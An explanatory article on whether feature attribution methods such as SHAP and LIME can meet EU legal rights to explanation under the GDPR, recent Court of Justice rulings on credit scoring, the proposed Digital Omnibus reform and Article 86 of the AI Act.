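# Can feature attribution methods satisfy a legal right to explanation?

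## What are a feature attribution and a right to explanation?

Many lenders use a computer model to help decide who gets credit. A rejected applicant may ask why, and the lender may answer with a short list of numbers, such as −30 for missed payments and −5 for income. Each number is a feature attribution, a measure of how much one piece of information about the applicant contributed to the model's result. Other companies and public bodies that use models to help make decisions can produce similar lists.

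A right to explanation is a legal right to an account of a decision that an automated system made or helped to make. European Union law gives this right to some of the people affected by such decisions, chiefly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act. Neither law mentions feature attributions, so companies, regulators and courts have to work out whether a list like the one above is enough.

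### From a person's data to a decision

The model in this example is a mathematical function that a developer has fitted to records of earlier borrowers. Its inputs are features, such as income or the number of missed payments. Its output is a score, which may be a number of points or an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender decides by comparing the score with a threshold. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses f(x) for the score of a person with features x and t for the threshold. The lender refuses the loan if f(x) < t.

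Suppose that the average applicant scores 600, that the threshold is 580 and that the refused applicant scored 565. The attributions divide up the 35 points that separate her from the average:

565 = 600 − 30 (missed payments) − 5 (income)

Any other features in the model contribute zero here. The general form is f(x) = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d, with one φ for each of the d features. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, calls "completeness".

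Feature attributions depend on the choice of baseline. If the lender compares the applicant with the people it accepted, who average 640 points, the difference to divide among the features becomes 75 points, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including the population average, a sample from the training data and an artificial case in which every feature is zero. They find no method that avoids such a choice, and they want anyone who publishes attributions to state which baseline they used.

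The threshold, however, is not part of the sum, so an applicant who receives only "−30" and "−5" cannot tell that she missed the loan by 15 points. The numbers also describe only the model. "Income −5" means that the model gave her a lower score because of her income, relative to the baseline, not that people with her income default because of it. Sarpong and Commey count confusing these two claims among the major sources of misreading where the stakes are high.

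### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, for example by ranking features by importance. Local attributions are easy to combine into a global explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a chart that averages the size of each feature's attributions over many applicants, ignoring plus and minus signs.

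Averaged weights don't show a refused person why they were refused, which is what they most want to know. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides one particular case. An applicant in that case who learned only the overall weights would wrongly look to their income for the reason. Courts have nevertheless accepted such explanations. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the weights that apply to cases in general.

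### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. The German credit bureau SCHUFA describes the model behind its new score as a sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and a consumer can redo the addition. Górski also considers logistic regression, a standard statistical formula in credit scoring, understandable without a separate explanation, though only to a reader with some training. But a readable score explains only the decisions based on it. According to an investigation that ntv's *Bericht* (2026) covered in September 2026, SCHUFA also uses scores that consumers do not see.

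Other models are too large to read. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the data through many layers of calculation. For these models, companies rely on post-hoc explanations, which separate software computes after training. Much of this software needs no access to the model's inner workings because it only feeds in altered data and records how the output changes.

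In a points table, the points an applicant gets for income depend only on income. A post-hoc attribution can look just like such a table, but Günther and colleagues show that the most widely used attributions behave this way only if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. In any other model, the number for income may also depend on age or missed payments, so two applicants with the same income can receive different numbers for it.

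### The main families of attribution methods

SHAP is the family of methods that lenders are most likely to use; *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in credit risk. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides a total among players according to the average amount each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features and the total is the model's score. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the approach in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They grouped six existing methods into one class and used results from game theory that guarantee a unique solution under certain conditions. Applying the rule to a model also requires a value function, which defines what the model "would predict" if only some of the features were known.

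LIME takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that even a very complicated model may look simple close to a single case. The program makes many altered copies of the person's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a plain weighted sum g to the results, choosing the weights so that the total of

π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all copies z is as small as possible. The factor π(z) is larger the more a copy resembles the original, so nearby cases count most. The user also sets a limit on how many features may appear in g. The weights of g are the explanation. If the model bends sharply even close to the person, no weighted sum will fit it well, and because the program draws its copies at random, two runs can give different answers.

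The LIME paper demonstrates the tool on a model that sorted internet forum posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. An engineer who sees this knows that the data are flawed and how to repair them. But the engineer can test any suspicion that the attributions raise because they have the model and the data, which a refused applicant does not.

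Gradient-based methods use the model's slope for each feature, which is how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. The best-known method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline case to the actual person, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the person's value and the baseline value. This works for neural networks, whose output changes smoothly. It is of little use for models built from decision trees, which are common for tables of personal data, because their output changes in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

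These methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations rank the features in the same order of importance.

### Who owes an explanation, and what it is for

The GDPR places the duty on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are processed, and gives the right to the person the data describe. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank or an employer. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, adds a duty that creditors owe to consumers. A different company often built the system. The AI Act requires that company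 to give the deployer usable instructions, but Article 86 gives the affected person no claim against it. The party that has to explain may therefore know little about how the model works, as Górski also points out.

A dispute over a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month shows how these roles can be split between companies. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how an Austrian operator turned down a customer because an automated assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her credit standing too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, not the operator, had told her too little about the logic of the assessment. The case went on to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025 on what the right to explanation includes.

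According to the Court's press release on that ruling, an explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". Górski lists similar purposes: understanding, contesting and recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something they control. Checking the data should be a separate purpose, because a wrong entry can cause an application to be rejected even if the model has no faults.

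These purposes require different information. To understand the refusal, the applicant may need little more than the main factors and whether each counted for or against her. To check the data, she needs the entries themselves. "Missed payments −30" does not show how many missed payments the lender has on file or when they occurred, so she cannot tell if one of them belongs to somebody else. To contest the decision, she needs grounds for an objection. If her age counted against her, she may have a legal argument even though she cannot change it. To do better next time, she needs to know what to change and by how much. A counterfactual explanation provides this by stating which changes to her data would have led to a different result.

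### Three working tests

We can judge an explanation against these purposes by asking whether it is faithful, whether the person can understand it, and whether the person can use it. No statute lists these three tests in this form. They are working tests to compare with the legal texts, which may require more or less.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) divide this into three requirements: the explanation should name only features that influenced the result, leave out only features that did not, and cover the model's whole rationale. Under their definition, a faithful explanation of a discriminatory model shows the discrimination. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only the full model is completely faithful, and aim instead for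 an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near the case being explained. The Court of Justice set a similar test when it required a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

Understanding depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no one can make sense of a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if they can see every weight. Sovrano and colleagues add that the law does not always require an explanation to fit each individual, and that it may address an "average" customer. That standard is sensible for a lender's letter. But people can misunderstand even a short list of features, because they draw conclusions that the numbers do not support. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient and a value of zero for someone aged 53. The doctor may well conclude that the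 model would assign the patient a higher risk at 53, but if the model's features interact, the predicted risk can fall instead.

Making attributions easier to read can also make them less faithful. Some financial institutions are trying out language models that turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* warns that the text may be plausible but not true to the model.

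Whether a person can use an explanation is a separate question, and the technical literature covers it less. Sovrano and colleagues group the properties of explanations under faithfulness, robustness (similar cases receive similar explanations) and complexity, none of which directly measures whether the recipient can use the explanation. Usefulness also depends on the recipient's purpose. An applicant who wants to sue may find "Age −20" the most valuable line in the letter, though it doesn't help one who wants a better score next year.

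## What must an explanation contain under the GDPR?

The case for a right to explanation in the GDPR rests on several provisions. Article 22 limits decisions that a computer makes alone, Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to inform people about such decisions, and Recital 71, part of the law's introduction, mentions an explanation. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these provisions create such a right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that they do, but it did not require an explanation to include a weight for each feature.

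### The provisions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

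Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same words to require a controller that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The controller must provide this information unprompted under Article 13, when it collects data from the person, and under Article 14, when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit bureaus do. Under Article 15, the person asks for it. Article 12 adds that the information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

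A lender gives the Article 13 notice when it collects the applicant's data, before it has a score to explain, so the notice can only describe how the system works in general. A refused applicant can make an Article 15 request afterwards, when the lender knows her score and could explain it.

Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision itself. It lists the explanation alongside the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22 includes those three safeguards but not the explanation. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't impose duties of their own.

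### The dispute over whether the right existed

Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, expected the GDPR to let people ask why an algorithm made a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the right to an explanation appears only in a recital. They also took "logic involved" to mean the general workings of the system, because Article 15 repeats the wording of Article 13, which requires a notice before any decision is made. On that reading, a lender can send a refused applicant a description of its scoring method and need not tell her why she scored 565.

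Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people to exercise their rights. For example, someone who doesn't know why a lender turned her down can hardly contest the refusal. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, also read the articles broadly and argued that people must be able to understand the information for themselves.

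Which kind of attribution could satisfy the GDPR depends on which side of this dispute is right. If Wachter and colleagues were right, a lender could give a global explanation, such as a chart of average weights, whereas under Selbst and Powles's reading it would have to tell the applicant something about her own score.

The Court of Justice adopted the broader reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court's Advocate General, who proposes an answer before the judges rule, had adopted the functional approach of Selbst and Powles (Richard de la Tour, 2024). The Court then reasoned that the main purpose of asking about the logic of an automated decision is to comment on the decision and contest it, which people can't do without understanding the reasons. An explanation that first emerges in a lawsuit therefore comes too late. The judges concluded that Article 15 gives people a genuine right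 to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The Amsterdam ruling of 2023, which required a company to disclose only general weights, is hard to reconcile with this conclusion.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The right applies only where there is an automated decision, and SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, maintained that it made none. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to name the elements of the calculation or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

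In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The score could meet all three conditions because the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. In those circumstances, the credit bureau, SCHUFA, owes the applicant the explanation. If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

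Whether the ruling applies therefore depends on how the lender uses the score. If the lender gives the bureau's score little weight, the score may not count as a decision, although the lender's own automated refusal still can. If an employee actually assesses the case and uses the score only as a minor aid, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has to rely on other laws, such as Article 86 of the AI Act.

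Attributions can also be incomplete when one company's model uses another company's score. Suppose a lender feeds a credit bureau's score into its own model and explains a refusal with "bureau score −40, income −5". The explanation may be correct, but it doesn't show which of the applicant's data account for the 40 points. To find that out, she needs a second explanation from the bureau.

The judges in the SCHUFA case did not have to decide what the explanation should contain, but the Advocate General, Priit Pikamäe, gave his view. According to Richard de la Tour, Pikamäe called for sufficiently detailed explanations of the method and of the reasons for a certain result. He thought the controller should generally name the factors and their respective weight "on an aggregate level". He saw no duty to disclose the algorithm, because he doubted that a very complex formula would be useful to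 someone who gets no explanation of it.

Pikamäe's formula combines a global explanation (weights on an aggregate level) with a local one (the reasons for a certain result). The two can differ, and Górski's example shows that aggregate weights alone can mislead an applicant about the reason for their result.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court considered what an explanation must contain in the dispute over the Austrian phone contract. The customer, known as CK, had been trying since before 2019 to find out why Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her unable to afford a contract at ten euros a month. Yet the company had told her that her credit standing was very good. It had also given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in it.

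Even a true statement that the weights were equal would have explained very little. In a score that is a plain weighted sum, the contribution of one factor, relative to the average person, is

φ = weight × (the person's value − the average value)

Suppose two factors each have a weight of 1, and a customer is 40 points below average on the first and exactly average on the second. The first factor accounts for her entire shortfall, although the weights are equal. The weights are also the same for every customer, so they can't show what set CK apart from people who got a contract.

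The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that it had broken Article 15, either by giving CK too little information about the logic or by failing to justify its silence. That decision became final. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that the company had done enough, even though it had supplied nothing new. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

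- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the range of ages that earns the same points

With this list, CK could have redone the calculation and seen which changes in her data would have raised the score. A feature attribution comes closest to the third item. In a model that only adds up points, a factor's attribution is the difference between her points for that factor and the average. If the model's features interact, the company has no fixed table of values and intervals to disclose.

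The expert also wanted CK to be able to check whether the company was telling the truth, which would require the company to release other people's results under the same rule. The Court of Justice describes a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, and Richard de la Tour mentions at least 25 comparable cases that are not anonymous. If the disclosed formula did not reproduce those scores, CK would know that it was not the real one. She had reason to be suspicious, because the company's answer gave her a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had led to her being refused the contract.

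The Vienna court then put a long series of questions to the Court of Justice. One was whether the company had to disclose, as a minimum, seven kinds of information, including the influence of the parameters and input variables on the calculated rating, which is almost a definition of feature attribution. The Court of Justice combined this question with two others and gave one general answer, without going through the seven items.

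### What the Court required

The person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. This wording comes partly from comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words for procedure and principles. The word for "meaningful" also varies. The emphasis is on usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, on relevance in Romanian, and on being both intelligible and of some value in German and English. The Court of Justice decided that these meanings complement each other.

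The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must describe the calculation that led to the decision. If the profile that the phone operator received differed from the result of the "equal weighting", Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain how it had arrived at that profile. An attribution must therefore be based on the same model, model version and data as the decision. This matters for a credit bureau that shows consumers one score and sells lenders others, as ntv reported of SCHUFA.

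It is less clear whether a post-hoc attribution describes the procedure "actually applied", even when the software runs on the right model. The lender in the earlier example compared a score of 565 with a threshold of 580. After the decision, the attribution software compares the applicant with the average applicant, who scores 600, and calculates what the model would predict without her income. The lender did neither when it refused her. In the lender's favour, the software runs the real model, so its output reflects how that model behaves. An opponent can reply that "−30" depends partly on a baseline that played no role in the refusal. The judgment does not address post-hoc explanations, so both arguments remain open. A lender that states its baseline and threshold beside the attributions would be in a stronger position than one that sends the attributions alone.

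The Court of Justice also ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a controller cannot simply hand over a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the automated process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot argue that the process is too complex to explain. Attributions seem well suited to these limits because they reduce a large model to a short list, but the person must be able to understand that list. The court's reasoning therefore counts against a printout of sixty Shapley values to three decimal places, or a letter that explains how the software calculates them.

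People must also be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. Attribution lists often don't make this clear, because lenders tend to show only the largest contributions, while the model may have used dozens of other features. A listed feature may also combine several pieces of data. An applicant who sees "Residential stability −12" cannot tell that the lender used her last three addresses and the dates she moved. This is why the Vienna expert asked for the data behind each factor.

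A feature can also receive an attribution of zero because its value matches the baseline. The lender still used that data, so a list that omits features with zero attribution is an incomplete record of the data used, though it may still explain the reasons for the decision well.

For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. The Court said the Vienna court "could" find this, "inter alia", so other explanations may also be sufficient. Attributions do not by themselves show how a change in the data would have affected the result. In "Missed payments −30", the −30 is that feature's share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average. She cannot infer from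 it that one fewer missed payment would have taken her score past 580. The lender has to change the entry and run the model again to find that out.

The right to check one's data is separate from the right to an explanation. The Court of Justice based it on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their personal data. The Court also indicated that CK could use this right of access to obtain the credit profile that the company had created for the phone operator. An applicant who receives attributions can therefore also ask for the data entries behind them.

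The Court summarised the Vienna court's question as whether people can demand an "exhaustive" explanation of the procedure and principles, but its answer repeats most of that wording without "exhaustive". Sovrano and colleagues count coverage of a model's whole rationale as part of faithfulness, which is more than the Court clearly demanded. However, the judgment also refers to "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, so a controller that leaves out an important factor for brevity takes a risk.

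### Weights and the causal link

De la Tour had proposed a stricter standard. In points 68 and 71 of his opinion, he wanted people to be able to verify the explanation as well as their data, and to check that the method and criteria have an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" with the result. In point 76 he added that an explanation should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, so that the person can see what information the controller used and how it weighed it.

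Attributions would provide the weighting de la Tour wanted, but they would be hard for an applicant to verify. She cannot derive a figure such as "−30" for missed payments from her own data, and a different method might give her a different number for the same prediction, as the survey by Sarpong and Commey shows. She would need access to the model to find out which number, if any, reflects a causal link between her missed payments and her score. De la Tour opposed giving her that access, holding that controllers need not disclose algorithms because people without technical expertise cannot understand them. As a partial substitute, he proposed anonymous examples of similar cases, and he acknowledged that the information people receive may not be enough to verify the result.

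The Court of Justice adopted much of the Advocate General's reasoning but left this part out. The judgment cites point 67 of the opinion for the right to an explanation, but not point 68 or point 71, and it omits the phrase about a causal link. The Vienna court had asked directly whether information is meaningful only if the person can determine that it is accurate. The judges confirmed that people can check their data and that the explanation must describe what really happened, but they did not give people the means to test the explanation.

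The controller therefore has a duty to tell the truth, but the applicant has no matching right to proof. A controller that describes a procedure it did not apply breaches Article 15, whether or not the applicant notices. Most applicants will not notice, because an attribution from the wrong model looks much like one from the right model. A company could exploit this deliberately, but an honest software mistake would be just as hard for the applicant to detect.

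The Court also did not say whether an explanation must include the factors' weights. Both Advocates General had relied on page 27 of guidelines adopted in 2018, where European data protection authorities recommend telling people about the factors and their aggregate weight. The judgment does not cite that page. It cites page 25, where the authorities ask for simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria for a decision. Paragraphs 57 to 66 of the judgment, which set out what the right contains, mention weighting only when discussing the company's claim of "equal weighting".

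A controller can therefore argue that it may comply without disclosing any weights, for instance by naming the data it used and stating what would have changed the result. But weights may sometimes be necessary. If an applicant cannot understand a refusal without knowing that missed payments counted for much more than income, the relative importance of the two is part of the relevant information. The Court left the national court to decide what CK should receive, and other national courts will have to make the same assessment for other models.

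### Trade secrets

Companies that refuse to reveal weights usually do so to protect a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Austrian law went further in protecting companies by denying people access to their own data, as a rule, whenever access would endanger a business or trade secret.

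The Court of Justice found this rule incompatible with the GDPR, because national law cannot fix the outcome in advance for every case. Instead, it held that a controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

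The answer SCHUFA gave OQ would now be legally risky. A bureau that wants to withhold factors that belong in the explanation must now show them to the authority or the court, which decides whether the bureau has to disclose them. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since controllers do not have to disclose the algorithm itself. Attributions appeal to companies for a similar reason, as they give some information about the result without revealing the formula. The protection is weaker for simple models, because someone who collected enough attributions from a plain points system, along with the data behind them, could reconstruct the table of points.

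The Vienna court saw a drawback in the procedure. If only the authority or the judge sees the details, the person still cannot check them or use them to contest the decision. But the procedure does allow a check that the person could not carry out alone. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand from a controller all the information they need for their work, and their staff are bound to secrecy. An authority with the model and the applicant's data could rerun the prediction, recalculate the attributions and compare them with the letter she received.

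### The proposed reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, contains the Commission's wording and changes for the member states to discuss. The Commission's version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. It would also widen the exception for contracts, which would apply even if a human could make the decision.

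The second change has the greater practical effect. At present, an applicant can object that automation was not necessary for the loan contract because an employee could have assessed her. Under the Commission's text, that objection would fail. The change from a right to a conditional permission may matter less, because under the SCHUFA judgment Article 22 is already a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

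The reform would not directly change what an explanation must contain, because the draft does not amend Article 15. A lender that relies on the wider contract exception would still have to explain its decisions. If the reform leads to more automated decisions, more people could have a right to an explanation.

Changes to access requests could do more harm to that right. Under the Commission's proposal, a controller could refuse an Article 15 request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this against an applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue for discrimination. The Council's May draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate abusive intent. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal weakens employees'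 data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

Member states resisted the new structure of Article 22 from the start. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written in March, welcomed its apparent removal from the Council's first compromise text. The May draft also returns to the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* confirms this for the accompanying recital. But the recital also appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts, that a human's ability to make the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. Under this approach, people would nominally keep the right, but lenders would still gain the wider exception.

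The member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They adopted a later version of the text than the May draft, so its wording on Article 22 may differ. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the main changes to the GDPR, including rules on personal data and AI training, but does not mention Article 22.

Controllers have to follow Article 22 of the GDPR as it stands until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a common text and it takes effect. Negotiations on that text can begin only when Parliament has its own position. It had none when Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported on the Council's agreement on 25 October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely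 preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The heads of state and government asked in March for agreement by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

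## What does Article 86 of the AI Act add?

The GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases, because it applies when a deployer, such as a bank or an employer, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

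The European Commission's original proposal for the Act did not include a right to explanation. The European Parliament added it in 2023. In a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call it the only individual right, in the strict sense, that the Act gives affected people.

### Who can ask, and about which systems

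Article 86 covers the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, filter job applications, evaluate students or decide on public benefits. Its entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a lender that refuses an applicant because such a system flagged her may owe her no explanation under Article 86. The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Article 86 therefore does not cover a hand-made points table.

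The provider, the company that develops the system, can take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers make this assessment themselves. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that companies may use these exceptions to avoid the Act's safeguards. But lenders will find them hard to use, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and estimating creditworthiness from personal data is profiling. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that the deployer of a high-risk system cannot escape the duty to explain by arguing that it used the system only for a minor task.

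The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so the person's own view carries weight. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) write in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report on Article 86 for the same Austrian ministry, that lawyers disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. They expect the answer to depend on the type and size of the loss. A loan applicant who suspects that her age counted against her can point to the fundamental right to non-discrimination, so she has a stronger case than someone who got the loan at a slightly higher interest rate.

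Hospes and colleagues also think companies could qualify as affected persons. That would rarely help a small firm that a bank has refused a loan, because Annex III covers only the credit scoring of natural persons.

### Decisions in which a human took part

Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so a human may make the final choice, although the AI Act Service Desk's short summary describes decisions "made by" such systems. It is less clear how much the output has to influence the decision. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and some commentators doubt that the right covers decisions that a system only helped to prepare.

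Hospes and colleagues reject that limit because recitals are not binding and cannot override the article. In their view, any significant influence on the content and outcome of the decision is enough. Wendehorst and Dorffner reach a similar result by arguing that lawmakers must have meant Article 86 to add something to the GDPR, so it has to reach further. They concede that the SCHUFA judgment, which brought some credit scores under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, removed much of the need for a separate right. AlgoSoc gives an example of the remaining need. A public body uses an algorithm to pick out people it suspects of fraud, and officials then investigate each of them. The GDPR right often does not apply there because the officials make the decision.

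Human involvement also limits what a feature attribution can explain. Suppose the lender with the threshold of 580 lets its loan officers approve applicants who score at least 560 if the rest of the file looks good. An officer opens the file of the applicant who scored 565, sees that her employment contract ends in three months, and refuses the loan. The attributions are still "missed payments −30" and "income −5". They may describe the score perfectly, but they omit the reason for the refusal. No attribution method can include the contract, because it was not an input to the model.

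A full explanation would state that the score fell below the threshold, that the officer could have approved the loan anyway, and that the officer refused it because of the expiring contract. Software can supply the first part, but the lender needs a record of the officer's reasons, made at the time of the decision, to supply the rest. Even that record may be incomplete, because people tend to follow automated recommendations more than they realise (automation bias).

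### The role of the system and the main elements

Hospes and colleagues read the "role of the AI system" as a question about procedure. On their reading, the deployer should explain at what stage and for what purpose it used the system, how much of the decision the output determined, how free staff were to depart from it, and whether they did so in this case. A lender can do this in a few sentences. Feature attributions don't help with this, because they would look the same whether the score settled the decision or an officer barely glanced at it.

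The meaning of the "main elements of the decision" is less clear, because the Act does not define them. Parliament's 2023 version required an explanation of the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data". The final text replaced "parameters" with "elements" and dropped the input data. Hospes and colleagues consider "elements" the broader word, since "parameters" suggests technical settings. They argue that the explanation should still include input data, because people can hardly exercise their rights without knowing what data a decision is based on. Lawmakers' removal of the reference to input data weakens this argument. The dispute matters little to most loan applicants, who can obtain their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, but it could matter where a system uses other data.

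Lawyers also disagree about whether the deployer has to say which features influenced the output most, the information that attributions provide. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, thinks that Article 86 does not generally require this, except where the features and their influence are themselves main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues, who discuss Hacker's 2024 comments on the Act, include the weighting of features in what the deployer has to explain because it can reveal discrimination.

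In practice, the two positions may differ little. If a lender refuses everyone who scores below 580, the features that lowered an applicant's score are main elements of the decision in any ordinary sense, and Hacker's exception would apply. If an officer decided mostly on other grounds, the score is only one element among several, and how each feature affected it is a detail. Neither position clearly requires numbers. An explanation such as "mainly because of two missed payments in the past year" could satisfy both, if it is true.

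The word "main" also lets deployers select what to explain, so a short list of features is easier to defend under Article 86 than under a standard that requires a model's whole rationale. They still have to select by importance to the decision, and the features with the largest attributions are the most important ones only if the method measures importance correctly.

### How lawyers and consumer groups read "clear and meaningful"

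Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so how much it has to contain depends on which rights a reader has in mind. The law professor Margot Kaminski made the general point about the GDPR in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019). Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors behind the decision.

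*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, quotes this passage and uses it to argue for a broad right to explanation. BEUC points out that the GDPR and Article 86 both use the word "meaningful", and wants the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to apply to both. An explanation should then cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, how the deployer used them and how it reached the outcome. BEUC also wants people to be able to detect breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, inadequate validation or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

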